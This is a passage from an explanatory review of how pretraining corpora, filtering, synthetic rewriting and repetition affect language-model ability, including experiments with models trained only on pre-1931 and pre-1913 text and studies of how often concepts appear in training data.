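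Rephrasing can also recover some value from pages that a filter would discard, which matters most when good text is scarce. Replacing half of the highly rated pages with rewritten versions of the lowest-rated ones raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0.

### Data progress or borrowed compute?

Gains from rewritten text count as data progress under the definition used here, but the multiplier can change a lot if it includes the compute used to rewrite the text.

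A model uses about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about 6 for each token it trains on. If the rewritten page is about as long as the original, each new token takes about 4 FLOPs per parameter of the rewriting model. That is 6.8 billion FLOPs with a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, the size Niklaus and colleagues preferred, compared with 7.2 billion to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the token. Rewriting text for a single run of that size therefore nearly doubles the total compute, which would reduce a multiplier of 5 to about 2.6. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same text adds less than 2% to the training compute, and each developer's share is smaller still if many use the same corpus.

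Rewriting text with a large model takes much more compute. REWIRE, another synthetic corpus, took about 352,000 hours of chip time because a 70-billion-parameter model wrote it. Niklaus and colleagues produced more text in 14,700 hours with their small rewriter, and their corpus gave better results.

This calculation leaves out the training of the rewriter, which could pass on knowledge as well as style. The evidence suggests that style matters more. In most of the tests, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters produced text at least as useful as one with 27 billion, even for students with 6.2 billion parameters. If the benefit came mainly from the rewriter's knowledge, the larger one should have helped more. Varied writing also mattered more than correctness. One rewriter gave complete solutions to its mathematics problems only 68% of the time, but its text was more useful than text from another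 model that always gave complete solutions in nearly the same format.

These results don't rule out some transfer of knowledge from the rewriters to the students, because even the small rewriters had trained on far more text than the students. Some researchers have begun to use a cleaner design, in which the rewriter is trained only on the corpus it rewrites, so no outside text can contribute. Knowledge transfer is more obvious when a model composes text with less help from existing pages. That approach did poorly in the Hugging Face comparison, where Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks and stories, scored 10.3.

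Filters also depend on other models, though much less. Llama 3 70B graded only 450,000 pages for FineWeb-Edu. If those pages averaged 1,000 tokens, grading them took about 6e19 FLOPs, a small fraction of the compute in a large training run. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese-led project's concern that Llama's licence might restrict anything trained on the resulting corpus. The project therefore had an openly licensed model grade the same pages with the same instructions, then rebuilt the filter.

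Some developers avoid model-written text. Microsoft pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and tried to remove AI-generated pages, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a blog summary of the data preparation. A modern corpus therefore doesn't need synthetic text, but without a matched model trained on rewritten text, we can't tell how leaving it out affected the model.

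### How a corpus changes scores without changing loss

Many of the gains from better text are large on benchmarks and small or absent in loss. This can happen because, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed, the corpus largely determines how loss on general text converts into loss on benchmark answers, while the architecture and optimiser settings matter little. Changing the tokeniser or the length of the passages also had little effect. For each set-up, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

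L_test ≈ K × (L_web − E_web)^κ + E_test

E_web and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given corpus could reach on the two kinds of text. K and κ set the shape of the curve.

Some of their models show the effect of the corpus directly. The models below all have about 420 million parameters and had processed about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer and Mamba is not.

| Corpus | Architecture | Average loss on web and other general text | Average loss on benchmark answers |
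|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predict general text equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model is much better at predicting benchmark answers. The model trained on the Pile predicts general text best, but it predicts benchmark answers less well than the FineWeb-Edu model. Loss on general text alone therefore wouldn't show that FineWeb-Edu is the best of the three corpora for predicting benchmark answers.

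More than 80% of FineWeb-Edu's average advantage over C4 comes from MMLU, where the loss on answers is 2.24 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.33 for the C4 model. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The effect of a corpus on ability at a given general loss therefore varies by task. Rephrased text shows a similar pattern, improving results on reading and factual questions but worsening them on HellaSwag.

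This is a difficulty for attempts to describe the quality of a corpus with a single number. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term Q to the formula from Hoffmann's group:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q is 1 for clean text and lower for damaged text, so poor quality has the same effect as fewer tokens. The constant γ sets how strongly quality matters. Subramanyam and colleagues tested the formula by adding measured amounts of noise to text, and loss changed predictably. A single Q works for damaged text because damage makes text worse for almost any purpose. Clean corpora on different subjects are harder to rank, because FineWeb-Edu would need a higher Q than C4 for MMLU and a lower one for HellaSwag.

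The results also support Byrnes's argument that better data mainly improves benchmark scores. But they don't show that architecture is unimportant, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models at the same loss and left open how much compute each architecture needs to reach it. A better architecture can reach a low loss with much less compute, as the transformer did when it replaced the LSTM, and the model then predicts benchmark answers better too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the corpus for the abilities they want and the architecture for efficiency.

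Their evidence on optimisers is narrower than their evidence on corpora. All the models in the analysis of optimiser settings used AdamW, so the study doesn't test whether Muon changes the curve. They also cite one method that does seem to change it, in which training starts with a shallow network and adds layers along the way. Models trained this way performed differently on benchmarks from other models with the same perplexity, so the recipe can sometimes affect benchmark performance even when the loss is the same.

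## Whether filtering still helps with very large compute

The filters behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard most of the web, so a developer with enough compute will run out of filtered text and must either repeat it or add pages that the filter rejected. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which is better when compute is unlimited. Their title refers to a well-known essay arguing that simple methods with more compute tend to beat clever human designs.

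For any corpus D, they define the best achievable loss as

L*(D) = the minimum of loss(D, M, N) over all M and N

where M is the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. If L* is lower for unfiltered text than for filtered text, the filter has removed something useful.

Training on all of Common Crawl many times over would take too much compute, so Mohri and colleagues drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool of 240 trillion. They then filtered each sample, which kept the ratio of filtered to unfiltered text the same as in the full pool. They trained dense transformers with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many passes over the same text.

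### Five filters against the whole pool

The main comparison used the smallest pool and five filters from DCLM's pipeline:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents that don't repeat themselves too much | 45.3% | 304 million |
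| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three filters above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

As compute rose, the unfiltered pool went from the worst of the six training corpora to the best. Models with 15 million parameters did better on filtered text, and even after 100 billion training tokens, the pool showed no sign of catching up with the four looser filters. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the pool eventually beat all five filtered corpora, and it did so earlier in training as the models grew. A model with a billion parameters trained on the whole pool reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

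Fourteen million tokens is very little text for models of this size, so the DCLM-Baseline result might reflect the small sample. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million filtered tokens, about seven times the filter's proportional share, but training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

Mohri and colleagues mainly measure average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. All three are clean or model-written text, so the choice shouldn't favour raw web pages. But models with equal loss can score very differently on exam questions, as happened with FineWeb-Edu and C4. They also tested their models on PIQA, ARC-Easy (simple science questions) and SocialIQA (everyday social reasoning), and saw roughly the same trends with much more noise. They didn't report scores on MMLU, where FineWeb-Edu had its largest advantage, so the unfiltered pool could need far more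 compute to beat filtered data on that test, or might never beat it.

### Random strings and shuffled words

The researchers added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool to see how much a model can tolerate. One was random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented words, each a string of three to eight random letters. The other was new web pages with their words shuffled.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, most of the pools with shuffled pages gave better results than the original pool after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the pool with eight times as much shuffled text as original text, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages keep some information, since a page about France that mentions Paris still contains both words after shuffling.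 Random strings contain no such information, and large models mostly learned to ignore them.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. A linear network of rank r, meaning that it can represent r independent patterns, has to learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. Its lowest possible error, beyond unavoidable noise, is

σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(ρ)

where the σ values measure the strength of the ρ patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. A small network has to leave some patterns out, and junk can crowd out useful ones. Once r reaches ρ, the sum is zero and the junk costs nothing. Real text doesn't divide so neatly into separate tasks, but the model shows how the same junk could harm a small network and not a large one.

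False statements are a different matter, because extra capacity doesn't help a model that has learned the wrong answer. In a second simple model, similar training examples vote on each answer. Suppose a share p of the votes is correct, and a filter keeps wrong examples at ρ times the rate at which it keeps right ones (ρ here is a new quantity). The filter then lowers the loss by

−ln(p + (1 − p)ρ)

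With ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.29 if half the votes are correct but only 0.025 if 95% are. To estimate p roughly, the researchers had GPT-5 mini judge web pages that matched questions from four MMLU subjects. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the right answer, but supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. Filtering for truth would help little at that ratio, though four subjects with distinctive keywords may not represent the web as a whole.

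### The extrapolation to 1e30 FLOPs

Larger unfiltered pools need more training before they overtake their filtered versions. With a billion-parameter model, the whole pool beat RefinedWeb after about one pass for a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes for 2 billion and ten for 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while with an 80-million-parameter model the largest pool never overtook its filtered version.

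Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they took from DeepSeek V4, and once assuming four passes over the pool. Both extrapolations give a crossing near 1e30 FLOPs. By the 6ND rule, that compute corresponds to a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained for roughly 40 passes under the fixed ratio, or about 170 trillion parameters under the four-pass assumption.

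The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates depend on the same small experiments. The billion-parameter model's crossing on the largest pool took about 6e20 FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than a billion in compute. The researchers also estimated some crossing points by extending the loss curves of shorter runs. Random samples of a few billion tokens contain few duplicates, but the full crawl contains many, which could also move the crossing. The estimate applies only to RefinedWeb, and the researchers made no projection for DCLM's stricter filter.

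No developer is known to have trained a model with anything close to 1e30 FLOPs. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, 5e26, is 2,000 times smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would still be about 1,000 times smaller. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase takes a little over four years, so the crossing could come in the early 2030s if growth continues and the extrapolation is right.

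### Ten passes over strictly filtered text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the ten-times-larger RefinedWeb text from which it was selected, using the same total number of training tokens. The repeated, strictly filtered text gave better CORE scores at every budget tested, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, or about 1.9e22 FLOPs. Its lead on MMLU was even larger.

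The result required a change of recipe. Stronger weight decay discourages a model from memorising text it has seen before. These are the CORE scores of the 12.6-billion-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline, always with 252 billion training tokens:

| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

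Ten passes lowered the score by 6.1 points with the usual weight decay and by 2.7 with the best setting. The group recommends raising weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of passes. Better corpora gave higher scores to begin with, but repeating them did no less damage than repeating worse ones.

The two studies differ mainly in how scarce the filtered text was. In the ten-pass run, the model had about two distinct filtered tokens per parameter. Mohri's billion-parameter model had fewer than 0.1 when it trained on RefinedWeb text from the smallest pool. Mohri's group also let both corpora repeat for as long as that helped, whereas the earlier study made only one pass over its larger corpus. Fang and colleagues expected a reversal, writing that many passes over DCLM-Baseline would probably do worse than a couple of passes over RefinedWeb when text is much scarcer than compute.

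The number of passes a real run needs shows how close developers are to that point. At 20 tokens per parameter, the requirements are roughly these:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens needed | Passes over DCLM-Baseline (3.8 trillion) | Passes over RefinedWeb (31 trillion) | Passes over the whole pool (240 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | 5.8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| 5e26 | 41 trillion | 11 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
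| 1e30 | 1,800 trillion | 480 | 59 | 8 |

A run the size of Grok 4's would already be at the limit of what Fang's group tested for DCLM-Baseline, but would barely exhaust RefinedWeb. The true limit for DCLM-Baseline is probably tighter, because most of its documents have near-duplicates. Removing the near-duplicates leaves about 765 billion tokens, which such a run would repeat more than 50 times. But companies also have code, books, licensed material and synthetic text.

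Developers can also compromise by repeating only the best documents. Fang and colleagues tried this with 7-billion-parameter models and limited text. They included up to five copies of each document, depending on its quality score, and got a CORE score of 41.2, compared with 40.4 for two cruder selection rules and 34.1 for a sample that kept the original duplicates. When good text was plentiful, using each of the best documents once worked at least as well.

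### Looser filters for larger runs

The best filter becomes looser with scale even when no text repeats. The researchers who developed benchmark-targeted ranking for *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared filters that kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web corpus. The strictest was best below about 1e21 FLOPs and the 10% filter around 1e22. Beyond about 1e23, their fitted curves favour keeping 30%. They summarise the trend as

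percentage kept = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is training compute. This trend is in benchmark scores rather than loss, so it meets one of the main objections to Mohri's evidence. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4e25 FLOPs, below today's largest runs. The researchers warn that it may fail near 100%, and the trend was much more gradual when they trained models of a fixed size on more text. Their starting corpus was also cleaned and partly rephrased, so keeping all of it isn't the same as training on the raw crawl.

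*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reported similar results for models that match images with captions. With a pool of 128 million examples, keeping the best 10 to 20% worked best in short training runs, but looser filters did better in longer ones. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this trade-off in language models, in which quality determines how much information each token carries and repetition reduces it by an amount that depends on scale. The formula predicted the loss from training on new mixtures, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15%. A developer could use such a formula to choose a filter for a given amount of compute instead of reusing the one that worked best in small trials.

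### A data multiplier that can shrink

A filter's compute multiplier therefore depends on scale, as some recipe gains do, but it can fall as compute grows. It equals 1 at the crossing point. Beyond that, training on the whole pool can reach losses that training on the filtered text can't reach with any amount of compute, so the filter's multiplier for those losses is zero.

This matters for Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data, because they measured it at 1e19 FLOPs, where every corpus had more text than training needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter's multiplier is 10 at 1e19 FLOPs and 1 at 1e30. If it falls steadily on a logarithmic scale, it is about 2 at 5e26. If it stays level until text runs short, it could still be near 10 at 5e26. The two cases imply very different shares of progress for data and recipes at the frontier, and nobody has measured which is closer to the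 truth.

Filters still help well above the scale of Patel and Han's runs. In tests of benchmark-targeted ranking with about 6e22 FLOPs, a model trained on text selected by DCLM's filter scored 63.1% on MMLU, compared with 54.6% for one trained on the unfiltered RefinedWeb corpus. Mohri's result gives reason to expect this advantage to shrink eventually, but it doesn't show that the advantage has already disappeared.

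Other parts of data curation may become more valuable with scale. Even Mohri's "unfiltered" pool had been through DCLM's careful text extraction. If an extractor drops a table, training longer on the remaining text won't recover it. A larger stock of distinct text also becomes more valuable as training runs grow, and Mohri and colleagues suggest that synthetic text might simply postpone the crossing by supplying more good tokens. Progress from data as a whole could therefore hold steady, or even grow, while the part due to filtering declines.

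Recipes and corpora also become harder to separate when text is scarce. When a model was trained for ten passes on a small, excellent corpus, much of the corpus's value came from doubling the weight decay, which is a recipe change. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes an extreme case, a benchmark called slowrun that fixes the text at 100 million tokens of FineWeb and allows almost unlimited compute. Progress on it has to come from recipes that get more out of the same text.

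### How much of a corpus training leaves unused

Models still seem to have a lot to learn from those pages. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 6.4 billion to 77.8 billion parameters, then let each one consult its own training corpus while answering questions. A search system found documents related to the question and added them to the prompt. Because the model had already trained on these documents, any benefit from them must come from something it had failed to learn or couldn't recall or use unaided.

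| Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6e21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 1.9e22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 7.0e22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 1.7e23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 7.3e23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The average multiplier is 4.9. The researchers calculated the multipliers from a curve fitted to the scores without retrieval, but the effect is also visible in the scores themselves. The fourth model scored higher with retrieval than the fifth did without it, even though the fifth had used 4.2 times as much training compute.

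Removing documents that shared long passages with MMLU questions made little difference, so overlap with the test does not explain the gain. The gain also did not depend on text that the model had never seen. The smallest model scored 58.6% when it could search only the documents from its own training run, compared with 60.6% when it could search the full collection.

The 5-fold figure reflects more than unused knowledge, because the search system included two other trained models. It also leaves out the extra compute needed to read documents for every question. The gains were larger in science and mathematics than in the humanities, and the researchers suspect that they come partly from the extra text giving the model more room to process the question. The multiplier fell to 2.9 for the largest model, which suggests that bigger models benefit less from search, so a better training method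 might improve frontier models less than these averages imply.

Models pretrained on a trillion tokens scored 53.4% on MMLU with DCLM's corpus and 42.9% with FineWeb-Edu. But when Llama 3.1 8B retrieved pages from each corpus to help answer the questions, it scored 74.5% with DCLM's and 75.2% with FineWeb-Edu. Retrieval selects a few useful pages for each question, so the quality of the average page matters less than it does in training. Still, FineWeb-Edu seems to contain the relevant information, and ordinary pretraining seems to extract less of it. Some of DCLM's advantage may therefore come from how well its text suits current training methods, and a training recipe that extracted more from each page could reduce the multiplier now credited to better data.

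## Models trained only on old text, and how far ability depends on concepts in the corpus

In their retrieval experiments, Fang's group studied information that training had failed to extract from the corpus. It is harder to find out what a model can do when the information was never there. Models trained on ordinary web text are little help, because web corpora mention almost everything and nobody can search trillions of tokens for every way of expressing an idea. Some researchers have therefore trained models only on text from before a certain date, which should exclude anything discovered or invented later.

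### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. When they released talkie in April 2026, it was the largest model of its kind that they knew of. Training used the usual 20 tokens per parameter and took about 2e22 FLOPs by the 6ND rule.

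They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of compute, but on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, according to the model card for talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*. Like DCLM, this comparison keeps the recipe fixed and changes the corpus, but the two corpora differ far more than two selections from the same web crawl.

The twins did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. That comparison is partly unfair, because many of the questions are about things that happened or became known after 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

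On the removed questions, neither more compute nor a better training recipe can make up for an old corpus. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier can only guess who was president of the United States in 1962, so the modern corpus has an infinite compute multiplier on such questions. The other half of the gap needs a different explanation, because it concerns things that people in 1930 could have known.

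Training a model only on old text doesn't make it good at representing the past, either. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, recent reasoning models score above 90% on knowledge questions and on filling in missing words. The chat version of talkie did poorly even at filling in missing words. But it beat both GPT-4o and the other open-weight models at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting.

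### Learning Python from examples in the prompt

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained without any text about digital computers could write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. They used HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model completes short functions and automatic tests check the results. Each prompt included several randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. The team tested pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on web text, with training compute ranging from about 1e19 to 1e22 FLOPs.

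The models trained on old text did far worse than their web-trained counterparts, though they improved slowly with scale. On the published chart, even the web-trained models solve no more than about a quarter of the problems. Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt showed a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoding line but changed the plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but say the ability is still far from notable.

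A model that writes the right program only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so luck matters a lot. A model that is mostly copying a line could easily change one sign by accident. Ciphers and inverse operations were also familiar long before 1931, so in this example talkie mainly lacked the notation rather than the idea.

Sloan (2026) writes in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, and that talkie shows a language model can't, "not really". The comparison is a little unfair, because a person would have lessons, weeks of practice and a computer to try things out on, while talkie had a handful of examples and no way to run its programs.

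In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, later trained both twins further on the same 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. The twins were then tested on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. The old-text twin fixed an average of 4.48% of them, or about 20, and the web twin fixed 5.75%, or about 26. The margins of error, 0.69 and 1.04 percentage points, overlap. After the same further training, the model whose original training text lacked nearly a century of writing was only slightly behind, if at all.

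Both models failed about 19 times out of 20, though, so the test left little room for a difference between them. A web corpus with more code might also have given the modern twin a larger advantage. And the lessons were full of Python, so the experiment suggests only that a concept needn't be in the pretraining corpus if it comes up in enough detail later, not that a model can do without the concept.

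### Scanning errors, subject matter and leaks

The twins' corpora differ in text quality as well as date. No text from 1930 was digital, so somebody had to scan the pages and transcribe them with software, and conventional transcription software makes many mistakes on old print. Levine and colleagues trained models on such transcriptions and on human transcriptions of the same texts. Averaged over 63 evaluations, the machine-transcribed text gave 30% of the learning efficiency of the human version. Cleaning up common errors with simple pattern-matching rules raised this to about 70%.

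If learning efficiency means the share of compute that does useful work, those rules were equivalent to using about 2.3 times as much compute, without adding any text. The remaining errors would raise the compute needed by a factor of about 1.4, which is worth only a point or two on a typical benchmark. Scanning errors could therefore explain a small gap in knowledge between the twins, but probably not a large one. Newer transcription systems built on AI models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so the text is no longer purely old. The team is developing its own transcription system.

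A collection of patents, court decisions and newspapers also covers different subjects from a web crawl, so some of the remaining knowledge gap may reflect what people chose to print rather than the age of the text. For this reason, talkie-lm, which maintains the project's code repository, warns users there to be careful with comparisons.

Modern text can also leak into an old corpus when a catalogue misdates a document or a later editor adds an introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks slightly inflate talkie's performance on later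 events. A leaked programming manual would be more serious because it would undermine the Python test, but nobody has reported finding one.

Another problem is that talkie's chat version isn't purely a product of out-of-copyright text, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing talkie*, a post about the release. The team first trained it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its replies during reinforcement learning and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues agree that the feedback shaped its behaviour; the 7-billion-parameter version came out of reinforcement learning writing in listicles. This problem affects any conclusions drawn from talking to talkie, but not the comparison between the twins, because the modern twin has no chat version.

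### A model from 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over leaks and had less text. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They went through the corpus about two and a half times, for a total of 140 billion tokens. For the chat versions, they allowed only answers using words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".

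They tested it alongside talkie and two models trained on modern text. The compute figures here come from the 6ND rule, and the figure for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, assumes ten passes over its corpus.

| Model | Text up to | Compute (FLOPs) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6e21 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 2e22 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
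| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 9e20 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 9e23 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

On these figures, training on old text looks very inefficient. talkie used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-2 XL and scored only one point higher on HellaSwag. TypewriterLM used about seven times as much compute as GPT-2 XL and scored well below it on two of the three tests. Luo and colleagues take TypewriterLM's tie with GPT-2 XL on the third, ARC-Challenge, as a sign of non-trivial reasoning, but guessing scores about 25% on that test, so neither model shows much reasoning ability.

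The HellaSwag results depend heavily on the style of the questions. Luo and colleagues first removed examples that needed knowledge from after 1800, leaving scenes of cooking, fishing, animal care and family life. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite examples in 1800s prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in period style |
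|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |

Removing modern topics made little difference. Changing the style cut Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2, even though Qwen3-4B had more than 40 times the compute, and it put talkie 11 points ahead of GPT-2 XL. The columns don't cover exactly the same questions, and a modern model's imitation of old prose may differ from real old prose. Still, on this test of everyday common sense, most of the apparent disadvantage of training on old text seems to come from unfamiliar English rather than missing ideas. The knowledge questions Levine and colleagues used are presumably in modern English too, which could explain some of the gap that remained after they removed the anachronistic ones.

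Luo and colleagues tested each model's factual knowledge by asking about 1,744 historical events, chosen because a modern model could describe and date them. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. For later events that share rounded to zero, and the model showed some knowledge of only 0.9% of them, or about nine events. The better of the two TypewriterLM chat models scored 6.2% before its cutoff and 0.1% after it. Both teams also measured how well their models predict short descriptions of events. The old-text models were markedly worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, did about equally well for all periods.

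The models could recall only a minority of the famous early events, although a large library of books from the time must mention most of them. Before its chat training, talkie fully answered just 2.9% of the same questions, so part of the difficulty was getting the model to express what it had learned.

Despite strict filtering, TypewriterLM's training data included text written after its cutoff date. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to long-running series, a yearbook of mineral resources (begun in 1882) and the journal of the House of Representatives (begun in 1789). The library's catalogue lists such series by the year they began, so much later volumes passed the date filter.

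### Counting how often a concept appears

Excluding text written after a certain date removes thousands of concepts from a corpus at once. An older line of research keeps the full corpus and counts how often each concept appears in it.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, on simple arithmetic and counted how often each number occurred in the Pile. GPT-J was more accurate with common numbers. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than when multiplying by 23, which is less common. On some tasks, its accuracy was over 70 points higher with the most frequent tenth of terms than with the least frequent tenth. Someone who has learned how to multiply can do it as easily with 23 as with 24, so GPT-J had evidently learned something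 less general.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% for questions with around ten such documents to more than 55% for questions with around 10,000. They also retrained a smaller model from scratch without the relevant documents for some questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell. This is one of the few studies of this kind with direct evidence that training on the documents causes a model to know the facts. The researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about rare facts well, but found that letting a model look up documents reduced the problem.

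Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) extended the counting to models that connect images with text, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They examined 34 models and about 4,000 concepts, and found that performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f in the training data:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀ f

Each gain of b points therefore takes ten times as many examples as the one before. If b is 10 and a model reaches 30% on a concept with 100 examples, it needs 1,000 examples to reach 40% and 10,000 to reach 50%. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for how similar the training and test images were.

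Later work suggests that how far ability depends on the corpus varies by task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of the Pythia models with statistics of the Pile. On factual questions, outputs most closely matched how often related phrases occurred together in the corpus, and the match was closer in larger models. In translation and mathematical reasoning, larger models performed better while producing more text that departed from the corpus.

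The most recent of these studies, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), looks at "monofacts", facts that occur exactly once in the training data. The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result, uses them to estimate how much remains unseen. If a sample of 1,000 documents states one fact each and 200 of those facts occur only once, the chance that the next document states a new fact is about 200/1,000, or 20%. A well-calibrated model should give roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen.

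Earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so nearly all of that probability went to falsehoods, and monofacts only led to made-up answers. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of plausible candidates, each of which is true with a probability between α and β. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected probability of a discovery is at most

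β × (monofact rate + calibration error + a term that shrinks as the data grow)

With a monofact rate of 20%, a β of 0.5, perfect calibration and plenty of data, at most 10% of the model's outputs could be discoveries. The theory also implies that a model makes one false proposal for each discovery if half the candidates it proposes are true, and nine if a tenth are true.

They tested this by training open-weight models from two families on sets of materials and DNA data with different shares of monofacts. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. A higher share of monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields. The variety of the training data didn't explain this effect, which weakened when repeated training made the models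 less well calibrated. So repetition can make a model less likely to find a new fact, even though Kandpal's results suggest that it helps a model recall a fact it has seen.

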